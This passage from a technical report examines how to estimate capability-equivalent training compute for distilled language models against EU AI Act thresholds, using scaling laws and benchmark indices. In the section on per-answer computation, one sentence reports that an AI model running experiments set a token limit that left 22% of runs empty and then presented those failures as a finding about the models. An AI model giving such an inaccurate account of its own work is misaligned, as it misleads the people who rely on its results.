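Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to its limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test their conclusions. Chinchilla beat a model four times its size trained with the same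 compute.

The law has two inputs, and a reference curve needs only one, compute. To get from one to the other, assume that the developer splits each budget between size and data in the best possible way. Since C = 6ND, choosing N fixes D at C/(6N), and the loss becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N reduces the second term and increases the third. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

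α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more data. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Putting these back into the law leaves loss as a function of compute alone:

L = E + K × (C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β)), with K = A × G^(−α) + B × G^β

This is the reference curve, and its inverse is

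C = 6 × (K/(L − E))^((α+β)/(αβ))

With the published constants, G is about 1.34, K is about 814 and the last exponent is about 6.5. That exponent makes the compute estimate sensitive to loss, so halving the difference between a model's loss and E takes about 90 times as much compute.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the same derivation and adds that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). The ratio would be constant if α and β were equal, but with these constants it rises slowly as compute grows. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced known faults in the constants to rounding and to fitting software that stopped too early, and published a corrected fit.

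### The example student's equivalent

Suppose that the example student, with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, has a measured loss of 1.96 on the kind of text that Hoffmann's team used. Their law puts an ordinary model of the same size and data at

1.69 + 0.175 + 0.148 = 2.01

so the teacher has lowered the loss by about 0.05.

To find the equivalent, subtract E from 1.96. The remaining 0.27 is the shortfall that the matching from-scratch model must also have. On the reference curve, the size and data terms stand in the ratio β to α, or 0.28 to 0.34, so the size term is 0.122 and the data term 0.148. Solving 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.122 gives about 23 billion parameters, and solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.148 gives about 2 trillion tokens. The equivalent compute is then

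6 × 23 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

This is 2.8 times the student's own training compute of 9.6 × 10²². An undistilled model with the student's size and data would have an equivalent of only 8.6 × 10²², so the teacher multiplied the equivalent by 3.2, slightly more than the 2.8 ratio.

The implied reuse share is

s = (2.7 × 10²³ − 9.6 × 10²²) / (6.3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 0.03

An equivalent of this size would move the student from just under the EU's 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models to clearly above it. The equivalent would still be about 1/37 of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

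The result depends on the assumed loss, and 1.96 is a fairly generous assumption. A drop of 0.05 in loss is a 5% drop in perplexity. Lu and Liu's best result on held-out text from the training collection was a 4.3% drop, for a student with only 30 tokens per parameter, and the advantage should be smaller for one with 250. The Apple law predicts an even smaller advantage. With its published constants, the example student would have a loss of about 1.87 with its teacher and 1.88 without, and rounding in the constants could account for much of the difference. These figures are lower than 1.96 and 2.01 because the two laws describe losses on different text. Solving Apple's law for ordinary training gives an equivalent of about 5 × 10²² FLOP, around half of what the student actually used. But this prediction is a long extrapolation, because the example has four times as many tokens as the longest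 Apple run and a teacher more than five times the size of the largest Apple model.

Inside the tested range, the Apple laws show a clearer benefit. Take a student with 546 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters and the same ratio. The distillation law gives the student a loss of 2.42, compared with 2.51 for ordinary training. The law for ordinary training is

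L = 1.220 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

and it reaches 2.42 most cheaply with about 820 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that is 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 2.2 times the student's own compute, and the reuse share is about 0.1. That is more than three times the share in the running example and over twice the middle estimate for Orca, so Barnett was right to doubt that one value would fit every case.

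### Holding the model's size fixed

The calculation so far lets the from-scratch model have any size. If it must have 8 billion parameters like the student, the size term stays at 0.175 and only the data term can shrink. To reach 1.96, that term must fall from 0.148 to 0.095, which takes about 9.5 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. The equivalent becomes

6 × 8 billion × 9.5 trillion ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP

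and the reuse share roughly doubles, to 0.06.

The two versions differ by a factor of 1.7 here, but they move apart quickly as the student improves.

| Student's loss | Equivalent, any size (FLOP) | Equivalent, 8 billion parameters (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 (no teacher) | 8.6 × 10²² | 9.6 × 10²² |
| 1.96 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 1.90 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.87 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
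| 1.86 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | None |

As the number of training tokens, D, grows without limit, the data term vanishes and the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model approaches a floor of 1.69 + 0.175, or about 1.865. An 8-billion-parameter student with a loss of 1.86 is below that floor, so it has no finite equivalent at its own size, although a larger model could match it with 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The fixed-size estimates become too high well before the loss reaches the floor. At a loss of 1.90, the student is still clearly worse than its teacher, whose predicted loss is 1.86, yet its fixed-size equivalent is above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and more than twice the compute used to train the teacher. The any-size estimate is 1.4 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the teacher's compute. For the teacher itself, the any-size estimate is 6.1 × 10²⁴, close to the 6.3 × 10²⁴ actually used.

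The student's floor of 1.865 applies to the training methods of 2022, so a student built with newer methods could get below it even without a teacher. This is consistent with the Apple team's finding that distillation doesn't change what a model of a given size can represent, because that finding concerns students and ordinary models with the same architecture, data and training method.

Fixed-size comparisons are still useful for measuring how much compute a developer saved by distilling when it needed a small model anyway. That was the purpose of the Apple comparison.

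### Losses on different text or tokenizers

A loss has no meaning apart from the text and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) used to measure it. Some text is more predictable than other text, so the constants of a scaling law depend on the text used to fit them. Hoffmann's constants came from a different collection than C4, the public collection of web text that the Apple team also used. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) therefore fitted new constants for C4, and its value for E was about 1.87 instead of 1.69. If an assessor mistakenly read the example student's 1.96 off the C4 curve, the remaining shortfall would be 0.09 instead of 0.27, and the equivalent would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 45 times too high and enough to trigger the presumption of systemic risk.

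Tokenizers cause errors of similar size. Loss is an average per token, and a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer tokens to predict, each of them harder. Suppose the example student's tokenizer produced 10% fewer tokens for the same passage. If the student predicted the whole passage equally well, its loss would be 1.96/0.9, or 2.18, and the same curve would give an equivalent of 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the correct figure. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this distortion, but the assessor then needs a reference curve in the same unit. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of several ways of shrinking models, compared each model only with its own earlier state and never put losses from different tokenizers on one scale. An assessor can't do that, because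 estimating an equivalent requires comparing the student with other models. The safe course is to train the reference models with the student's tokenizer and test all the models on the same text.

Even with a single tokenizer, the equivalent depends on the test text. Lu and Liu also trained ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models on different amounts of data, so their students' fixed-size equivalents can be read directly from the results, without a formula. One student was trained on 50 billion tokens by an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had been trained on 100 billion. On held-out training text, this student did about as well as an ordinary model would with 70 billion tokens, or 1.4 times its own number. On the 11 other collections, it matched an ordinary model trained on roughly 86 billion tokens, or 1.7 times its own number.

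The differences are much larger for students trained on narrow or repetitive material. Cheng's team fine-tuned small students of three sizes on a teacher's worked answers. With about twelve passes over the same material, loss on question answering rose for all three, by 0.29, 2.55 and 4.85 nats. With nine times as much distinct material and the same total training, it fell by around 1 nat for each. Less repetition also helped on three other sets of questions, but only the set most like the training material showed a net gain. Ghita, Desai and Boier, at the chip company Nvidia, shrank a 32-billion-parameter model in stages to 16% of its size while training it to sort financial headlines (*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, 2026). Its performance on the headlines declined gradually and predictably, but its scores on general-knowledge tests collapsed much earlier. An equivalent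 based on headlines would greatly overstate what such a student can do on other tasks.

### Students trained on answers and reasoning

The Apple law covers students trained to match a teacher's full probabilities, not those trained on its written output. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to carry over to that second case, but they didn't test this and say they can't be sure. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also restricts these laws to distillation during pre-training, on existing text.

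A side experiment by the Apple team suggests that loss could seriously understate the ability of students trained on written output. When the team kept only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position, the student's loss rose by 0.11 nats, twice the benefit assumed for the example student. Students trained only on the teacher's single most likely token became overconfident, which raises loss sharply. Text filtered for correct, well-written answers probably has a similar effect, since it lacks most of the variety of ordinary writing. A student trained on it may solve more problems than before and still be worse at predicting a random web page.

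Reasoning training further weakens the link between loss and ability. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own solutions to mathematics problems and a teacher, already trained to reason by trial and error, scores every token. Their students had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and each run lasted at most 580 updates, which is tiny compared with training on trillions of tokens. Accuracy on new problems still depended heavily on the teacher. The 14-billion-parameter student peaked at 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest.

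Bao's team did find regular laws, but for accuracy instead of loss. Their formula predicts a student's lowest error rate from its size, the teacher's size and the teacher's score. Fitted without the largest models, it predicted those models' results to within one percentage point. The capacity gap appears here too. Larger teachers helped only until they were about the student's size, and the smallest student peaked at 40.8% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

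These laws can't be inverted to give an equivalent, because they relate one distilled student to another and include no models trained from scratch with increasing compute. The Chinchilla curve includes such models, but it uses loss on general text, which can miss improvement in a particular skill. A few hundred updates on mathematics problems would probably leave a student's loss on general text about the same or slightly higher, so its equivalent compute would stay flat or fall while its mathematics improved.

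## Estimating the equivalent from benchmark scores

Benchmark scores offer another way to estimate the equivalent. They can reflect improvements that loss misses, and anyone who can send the model questions can collect them. The assessor gathers scores for many models with published training compute, combines each model's scores into a capability index, and fits a curve relating the index to compute. The student's equivalent is the compute at which the curve matches the student's own index.

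### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, developed this method using only existing models. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 public models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different scales, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The collection included Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text and so resemble distilled students.

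The first step reduces eight scores to a few numbers, which is possible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores, or component, that varies most from model to model. It then finds a second component, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

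Write S for a model's values on these three components. Within a family, S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The line explained over 90% of the variation in the first component within each family.

The next step links S to performance on whatever task the assessor cares about. If E is the error rate on that task, between 0 and 1, then

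E ≈ h × σ(β·S + α), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so predicted scores can't exceed 100%. β contains one weight for each component, α is a constant, and h, which is between 0.8 and 1, accounts for a model getting some answers right by guessing.

Now call the quantity in brackets P. Since S is linear in log C within a family, P is too, and a few models from one reference family are enough to fit P = w log C + b. For any other model, the assessor calculates P from its scores and solves for the compute:

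log C̄ = (P − b)/w

Ruan and colleagues describe C̄ as the compute a model in the reference family would need to match the model being measured. This is capability-equivalent compute, with the training method of their chosen family, Llama 2, as the reference recipe. The weights in β depend on the target task, so one student can have several equivalents. For agent tasks, which take many steps, the fitted weights heavily emphasize programming, so a student that codes well would get a higher equivalent there than on a test of general knowledge.

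The team tested the method by fitting it to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute used for the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicting the results of 30 larger ones. Its predictions were much better than those based on training compute alone. The team also published predictions in advance and later tested them on 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These tests support the claim that ordinary benchmarks predict performance on other tasks. They are weaker evidence for the conversion to FLOP, because the largest Llama 2 model used about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and any equivalent above that is an extrapolation.

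### The example student on three benchmarks

Llama 2 is a convenient reference for the example student. Meta trained all three models on 2 trillion tokens, the same amount the student saw, and the smallest is nearly the student's size. A simplified version of the method takes one benchmark at a time. If p is the score as a fraction, fit a straight line between ln(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the sigmoid, and the logarithm of compute. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Meta's published scores give

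log₁₀ C = 23.347 + (ln(p/(1 − p)) + 0.801)/1.952

Suppose the teacher's text was mostly worked mathematics, and the student scores 55% on GSM8K, 20% on HumanEval (short programming tasks) and 50% on MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects).

| Benchmark | Llama 2 scores at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters | Student's score | Equivalent (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.3%, 54.8%, 68.9% | 50% | 1.2 × 10²³ |
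| HumanEval | 12.8%, 18.3%, 29.9% | 20% | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| GSM8K | 14.6%, 28.7%, 56.8% | 55% | 7.2 × 10²³ |

The student's scores are invented. They were chosen so that the geometric mean of the three equivalents is 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as the estimate from loss, so the agreement is not evidence for either estimate. The spread among the three is realistic, however. The mathematics equivalent is six times the general-knowledge one, and the implied reuse share ranges from about 0.003 on MMLU to 0.1 on GSM8K.

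An assessor who used MMLU alone would also find the student only just above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. If the student scored 48% instead of 50%, its equivalent would be 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. Rewording the questions can easily move a score by two points.

### The Joint Research Centre proposal

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) uses principal components to judge whether a model matches the most advanced ones, which is the AI Act's capability test for systemic risk. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, is outside advice and doesn't state the Commission's position.

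They suggest six benchmarks. Four are sets of questions or short problems: MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with ten answer options), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), the hardest level of MATH (competition problems), and HumanEval. The other two, subsets of SWE-Bench Verified and MLE-Bench, test whether a model can carry out longer jobs in software and machine-learning engineering. A worked example with 33 models uses only the first four. It keeps the first component and gives

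score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

With benchmark scores of 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2%, OpenAI's GPT-4o gets 0.99 before the weights are rounded. Hobbhahn and colleagues use that as an illustrative cut-off and leave the choice of the actual reference model to the regulator. By July 2025, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. They recommend updating the benchmarks, the cut-off and the test instructions every six months because the legal standard changes with the most advanced models.

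This procedure ranks a model against GPT-4o but doesn't estimate compute. A regulator could estimate it from the three Llama 3.1 models in the table, which were trained with about 7.2 × 10²³, 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and score −1.80, −0.02 and 0.52. Extrapolating a straight line fitted to all three puts the GPT-4o cut-off at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while extrapolating from only the two largest puts it at 1.8 × 10²⁶, three times as high.

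The proposal tests models in stages to save effort, which could let distilled specialists avoid the tests they would do best on. Any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro stops at the first stage and is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities. A small student trained on mathematics and code might solve problems at the level of the best models but still score below 65% on this broad exam, so nobody would need to run the mathematics test on it. On a smaller scale, GPT-4o mini scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro and would stop there, while Amazon's Nova Pro, which has a lower overall score, would go on to the second stage. The percentages are only illustrative, and a regulator could keep specialists in the process by letting a model continue if it scores high on any one test.

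The example's data are also rough, as the paper acknowledges. They give Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters a score of 73.3% on the hardest MATH problems, far above GPT-4o, and the 13-billion-parameter version a score of zero. The paper filled in some missing scores statistically, which may explain the first figure. It found the ranking robust, with over 95% of pairs of models staying in the same order after any one benchmark was dropped. But most of those pairs are far apart, like Llama 2 and o1. A regulator cares about models near the cut-off, such as Mistral Large, which scored 0.94 against GPT-4o's 0.99.

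### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a score for nearly every model on every test. Such complete data is hard to maintain over several years. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so old and new models are rarely scored on the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this requirement by using item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams.

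The model behind it, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each AI model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a. The expected score is

score ≈ σ(a × (c − d))

A model whose capability (c) equals a benchmark's difficulty (d) should score 50%. If the slope (a) is steep, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. Software searches for the values of c, d and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models whose results show how much harder one test is than the other. Epoch AI currently combines 41 benchmarks in this way.

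In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian version, which calculates a range of plausible values for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as the reason. Within two weeks, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reported a weakness. No finite capability produces a score of exactly 100% on an S-shaped curve, so perfect scores have to be lowered slightly, or clipped. The inverse sigmoid is 4.6 if they are clipped to 99% and 6.9 if they are clipped to 99.9%. This difference is large, and there is no evidence to support choosing either value.

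ECI values are not in units of compute, so converting them to a compute equivalent requires a further fit of ECI against training compute. The data for that fit are limited. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute figures are scarce for recent closed models and that coverage of small models is patchy because Epoch prioritizes the frontier. The example student, at about 10²³ FLOP, is one of these small models. Of the three methods, only that of Ruan and colleagues directly produces a figure in FLOP.

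ECI values also change as new results arrive. Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by late October 2026 Epoch listed it at 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An assessor should therefore take the ECI values for the student and the reference models from the same edition.

### Students with uneven profiles

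The choice of benchmarks affects the result more than the choice of statistical method, especially for distilled models, with their uneven abilities.

The best-known early case is the set of students that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek made the students by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems in areas such as mathematics and code. One student started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so the other Llama 3.1 models can serve as its reference family. DeepSeek and Meta both published results on MATH and GPQA, but DeepSeek used a 500-problem sample of MATH and the companies' test procedures differed.

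| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 scores at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | DeepSeek's 8-billion student | Equivalent (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.8%, 46.7%, 51.1% | 49.0% | About 2 × 10²⁵ |
| MATH | 51.9%, 68.0%, 73.8% | 89.1% | Above 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The science equivalent is around 25 times the compute used to train the student's starting weights. The mathematics score is higher than that of any model in the reference family, and extending the fitted line would put the equivalent at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over a hundred times the science figure. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but the mathematics equivalent is clearly higher than the science one. DeepSeek's own comparison shows the same pattern, with the student about level with GPT-4o on GPQA (49.0% against 49.9%) and far ahead on the AIME, a mathematics competition (50.4% against 9.3%).

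Both equivalents are above 10²⁵ FLOP, which would place a model small enough to run on a good home computer among those presumed to pose systemic risk. Much of this comes from comparing a student that reasons at length with Llama models that mostly don't, so the figures combine the teacher's help with the benefit of reasoning. They also omit the areas where the student is probably weakest, since DeepSeek's published table for its students covers only mathematics, science and programming.

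Comparing an older student, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the Llama 3.1 models avoids both differences in test conditions. Google distilled Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Neither Flash nor the Llama models were built for long reasoning, and Hobbhahn's team tested them all with the same procedure. On MMLU-Pro, Flash scored 68.4%, almost the same as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, for an equivalent of about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On HumanEval, its equivalent is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Flash beat the largest Llama by 18 points on GPQA and 16 on the hardest MATH problems, so those equivalents are above 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Whether Flash's equivalent exceeds the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold therefore depends on the test. Google's training methods and data also differ from Meta's, so distillation can't explain the whole gap.

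Published results for distilled students from 2026 can be even narrower. On mathematics problems, the 14-billion-parameter student that Bao's team trained scored almost ten points higher when taught by its largest teacher than by its smallest. If scores on those problems rose with compute as they do for Llama 3.1 on MATH, switching from the smallest teacher to the largest would multiply the student's mathematics equivalent by about 16. Those results give no equivalent for other subjects, so a regulator that accepted the mathematics figure as a general one would be assuming that the student improved just as much in history and law.

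Leading models also have uneven profiles, though the differences are smaller. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the ECI restricted to mathematics and 164 on one restricted to software engineering, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower than Astra overall but three points higher in software engineering. A single score cannot show this kind of reversal. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a more extreme case, in which most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. The post uses four skill scores instead of one. An assessor could similarly report a distilled student's compute equivalent for each area alongside the average.

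### Real work and the benchmark basket

Even a broad basket of benchmarks contains mostly tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI has tested how much this matters by giving leading models pieces of its own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments, and grading the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average in the first round. The two models also had similar scores on the ECI.

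Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead the ECI. So a model can top the index and still fall short of what an employer would accept, and an equivalent fitted to the index does not show this shortfall.

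The work tasks are few and come from one organisation, and other testers choose different ones. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect advanced AI to have the most effect, which is reasonable, but another model might have ranked first on a set with more software engineering tasks.

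Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can diverge from useful work. Benchmark designers favour tasks with answers that a program can check, and they often set the difficulty to separate current models from earlier ones, without reference to what people can do. Developers sometimes train towards the tests. The preference for checkable tasks may be a particular problem when measuring a student trained on filtered answers, because the filter usually keeps answers that a program could check.

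For legal use, rule-makers should choose the benchmarks to fit the rule's purpose before anyone tests a model. If the threshold is meant to catch broadly capable models, general knowledge, reasoning, programming and long tasks should all count, with weights fixed in advance. Principal component analysis can't determine which abilities should count. In the Joint Research Centre example, the four weights were almost equal, at 23 to 26% each after standardisation, so choosing a second mathematics test would have moved the index towards mathematics more than any refinement of the weights.

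### Saturated and flawed tests

A benchmark distinguishes models only over a limited range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty measure ability precisely within a narrow range, while the same number spread from easy to hard cover a wide range with more noise at each level.

On the GSM8K line, one more percentage point raises the equivalent by about 5% near a score of 50%, but going from 98% to 99% multiplies it by 2.3. Hobbhahn's team would drop a benchmark once the three best models are within one point of the ceiling, but a test can become useless for estimating equivalents before then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, along with 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. If the three best models all scored 98% on a benchmark, the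 rule would keep it, even though their equivalents would depend on a handful of questions.

Small students have the opposite problem. On a very hard test, they and the small reference models all score close to zero or to the rate for guessing, where the curve is too flat to invert. In the Joint Research Centre data, the smallest Llama 3.1 model scored 10.6% on GPQA, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. An assessor of the example student would do better with tests on which Llama 2 models score between about 20% and 80%. Today those are fairly old tests whose questions have circulated for years, so the student or its teacher may have trained on them.

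Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower its ceiling, the highest score a model can be expected to reach. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and an assessor who expects the curve to reach 100% will mistake the missing points for a lack of ability. On the GSM8K line, a score of 99% corresponds to seven times as much compute as a score of 95%. The formula used by Ruan and colleagues accounts for guessing, which raises the lowest scores, but not for faulty questions. Hobbhahn's team would let the regulator lower the ceiling for tests with such questions.

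Faulty benchmarks are common enough to justify checking each one before using it. In its October 2026 reviews, Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others, according to Mantell and Stewart. Flaws do less harm if they affect the student and the reference models equally, but that is unlikely when scores are near the ceiling. There, the stronger model makes fewer real mistakes, and faulty questions account for most of the points it loses.

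### Computation spent on each answer

Scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computation a tester allows. Of these, computation per answer has the largest effect on distilled reasoning models. When DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student model answered each AIME problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer, its score rose from 50.4% to 80.0% without further training.

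Too small a token allowance is just as misleading. In the Joint Research Centre table, DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.1% on GPQA because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer, whereas DeepSeek had reported 71.5%. R1's overall score of −2.66 is below that of the smallest Llama 3.1, while DeepSeek-V3, from which R1 was built, is well above the GPT-4o cut-off at 1.83. Because of the token limit, converting R1's score to compute would have put one of the strongest open models of its time below 10²⁴ FLOP. AI models can make the same mistake when they run tests themselves. In Epoch's work tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

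Top benchmark scores now take a great deal of computation. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 65 points, but it averaged 45 minutes a task and wrote 275 million tokens over the nine test suites, almost four times the median (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). More time doesn't always produce a better score, though. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

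An assessor correcting a benchmark score for reasoning would have to use a different correction for each model and technique, rather than subtract a fixed number of points. Ruan and colleagues found that the benefit of written-out reasoning over ordinary answers grew markedly as models became more capable. The benefit of taking a vote among several reasoned answers grew less.

A better approach is to run the student and the reference models at the same settings, then repeat the tests at several budgets. The Joint Research Centre proposal specifies many of these settings. Prompts should ask for step-by-step reasoning and include no worked examples, and scores on most question sets should be averaged over three runs. For longer tasks, models should have basic tools to run commands and edit code. The proposal doesn't set a token limit, but R1's result shows that one is needed. The limit should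 be high enough that few answers are cut off, and it should be reported with the published equivalent. If the example student reached 55% on GSM8K only with ten attempts per problem, its mathematics equivalent of 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP would apply only to users willing to pay for ten attempts.

### General indices and tests of dangerous capabilities

Compute thresholds exist largely because of concern that models could cause serious harm, such as by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A general index measures this risk only indirectly. A student trained on a teacher's security research could be mediocre overall but very good at breaking into software, and a broad average would hide the danger. Hobbhahn's team make a similar point about their own method, noting that coding benchmarks would be ineffective for assessing biological capabilities.

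One answer is to build an index for each dangerous field. In October 2026, Epoch AI's cybersecurity version of the ECI gave the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a score of 160. The leading models scored 171, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The ranking is also a poor guide to absolute danger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, despite its lag, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each.

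Such results are harder to convert into compute than general scores. A reference curve needs models of known compute across the whole range, but few older or smaller models have taken recent security tests, and many would score zero, which leaves nothing to fit. The conversion would also add little. If a student can build a working browser attack, an official deciding on safeguards doesn't need to know whether a from-scratch model would need 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP of training to do the same.

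General benchmark scores are a better basis for an equivalent than dangerous-capability scores, since they are available for many models with known compute and rise fairly steadily with scale. They also suit a rule for deciding whether a student belongs in the same class as models above a threshold. Dangerous-capability tests should have their own pass marks, so that a model can face extra duties even when its equivalent is low. For the example student, a report would give 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP as the general figure, with a range of 1.2 to 7.2 × 10²³ across subjects, and list any security or biology results separately as tasks completed or failed.

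## Choosing the from-scratch recipe to compare with

The general figure of 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP for the example student assumes that the hypothetical from-scratch developer works as Meta did on Llama 2 in 2023. A developer with better methods would reach the same scores with less compute, so the student would get a lower equivalent. If another recipe needs M times less compute than Llama 2's at the student's level of performance, then

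equivalent on the other recipe = 2.7 × 10²³ / M

An M of 2.7 lowers the student's capability-equivalent compute to the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, and an M of 2.8 lowers it to the compute its developer actually used. Real recipes can differ by a factor of 40 or more.

### Four candidate recipes

A public recipe frozen at a set year is the easiest to administer. Researchers fit the curve once, anyone can check it, and a model's equivalent never changes. An early draft of California's SB 1047 used this approach, with 2024 as the year. But as ordinary training improves, a frozen curve treats distilled and undistilled models unequally. Suppose another company trains a model without a teacher in 2026, and better methods let it match the example student with 9 × 10²² FLOP. The EU would count the compute the company used, so the model would fall below its 10²³ threshold. The frozen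 curve would put the student well above the threshold, even though the two models have the same scores. A frozen recipe makes sense for a law aimed at a fixed level of ability, provided the law applies the curve to undistilled models too.

Using the best public recipe available today removes that inequality, because it compares the student with models that a developer could train now. But the same student's figure falls every year, and somebody has to fit a new curve each time. Somebody also has to judge which recipe is best, since the one that leads in mathematics may trail in general knowledge.

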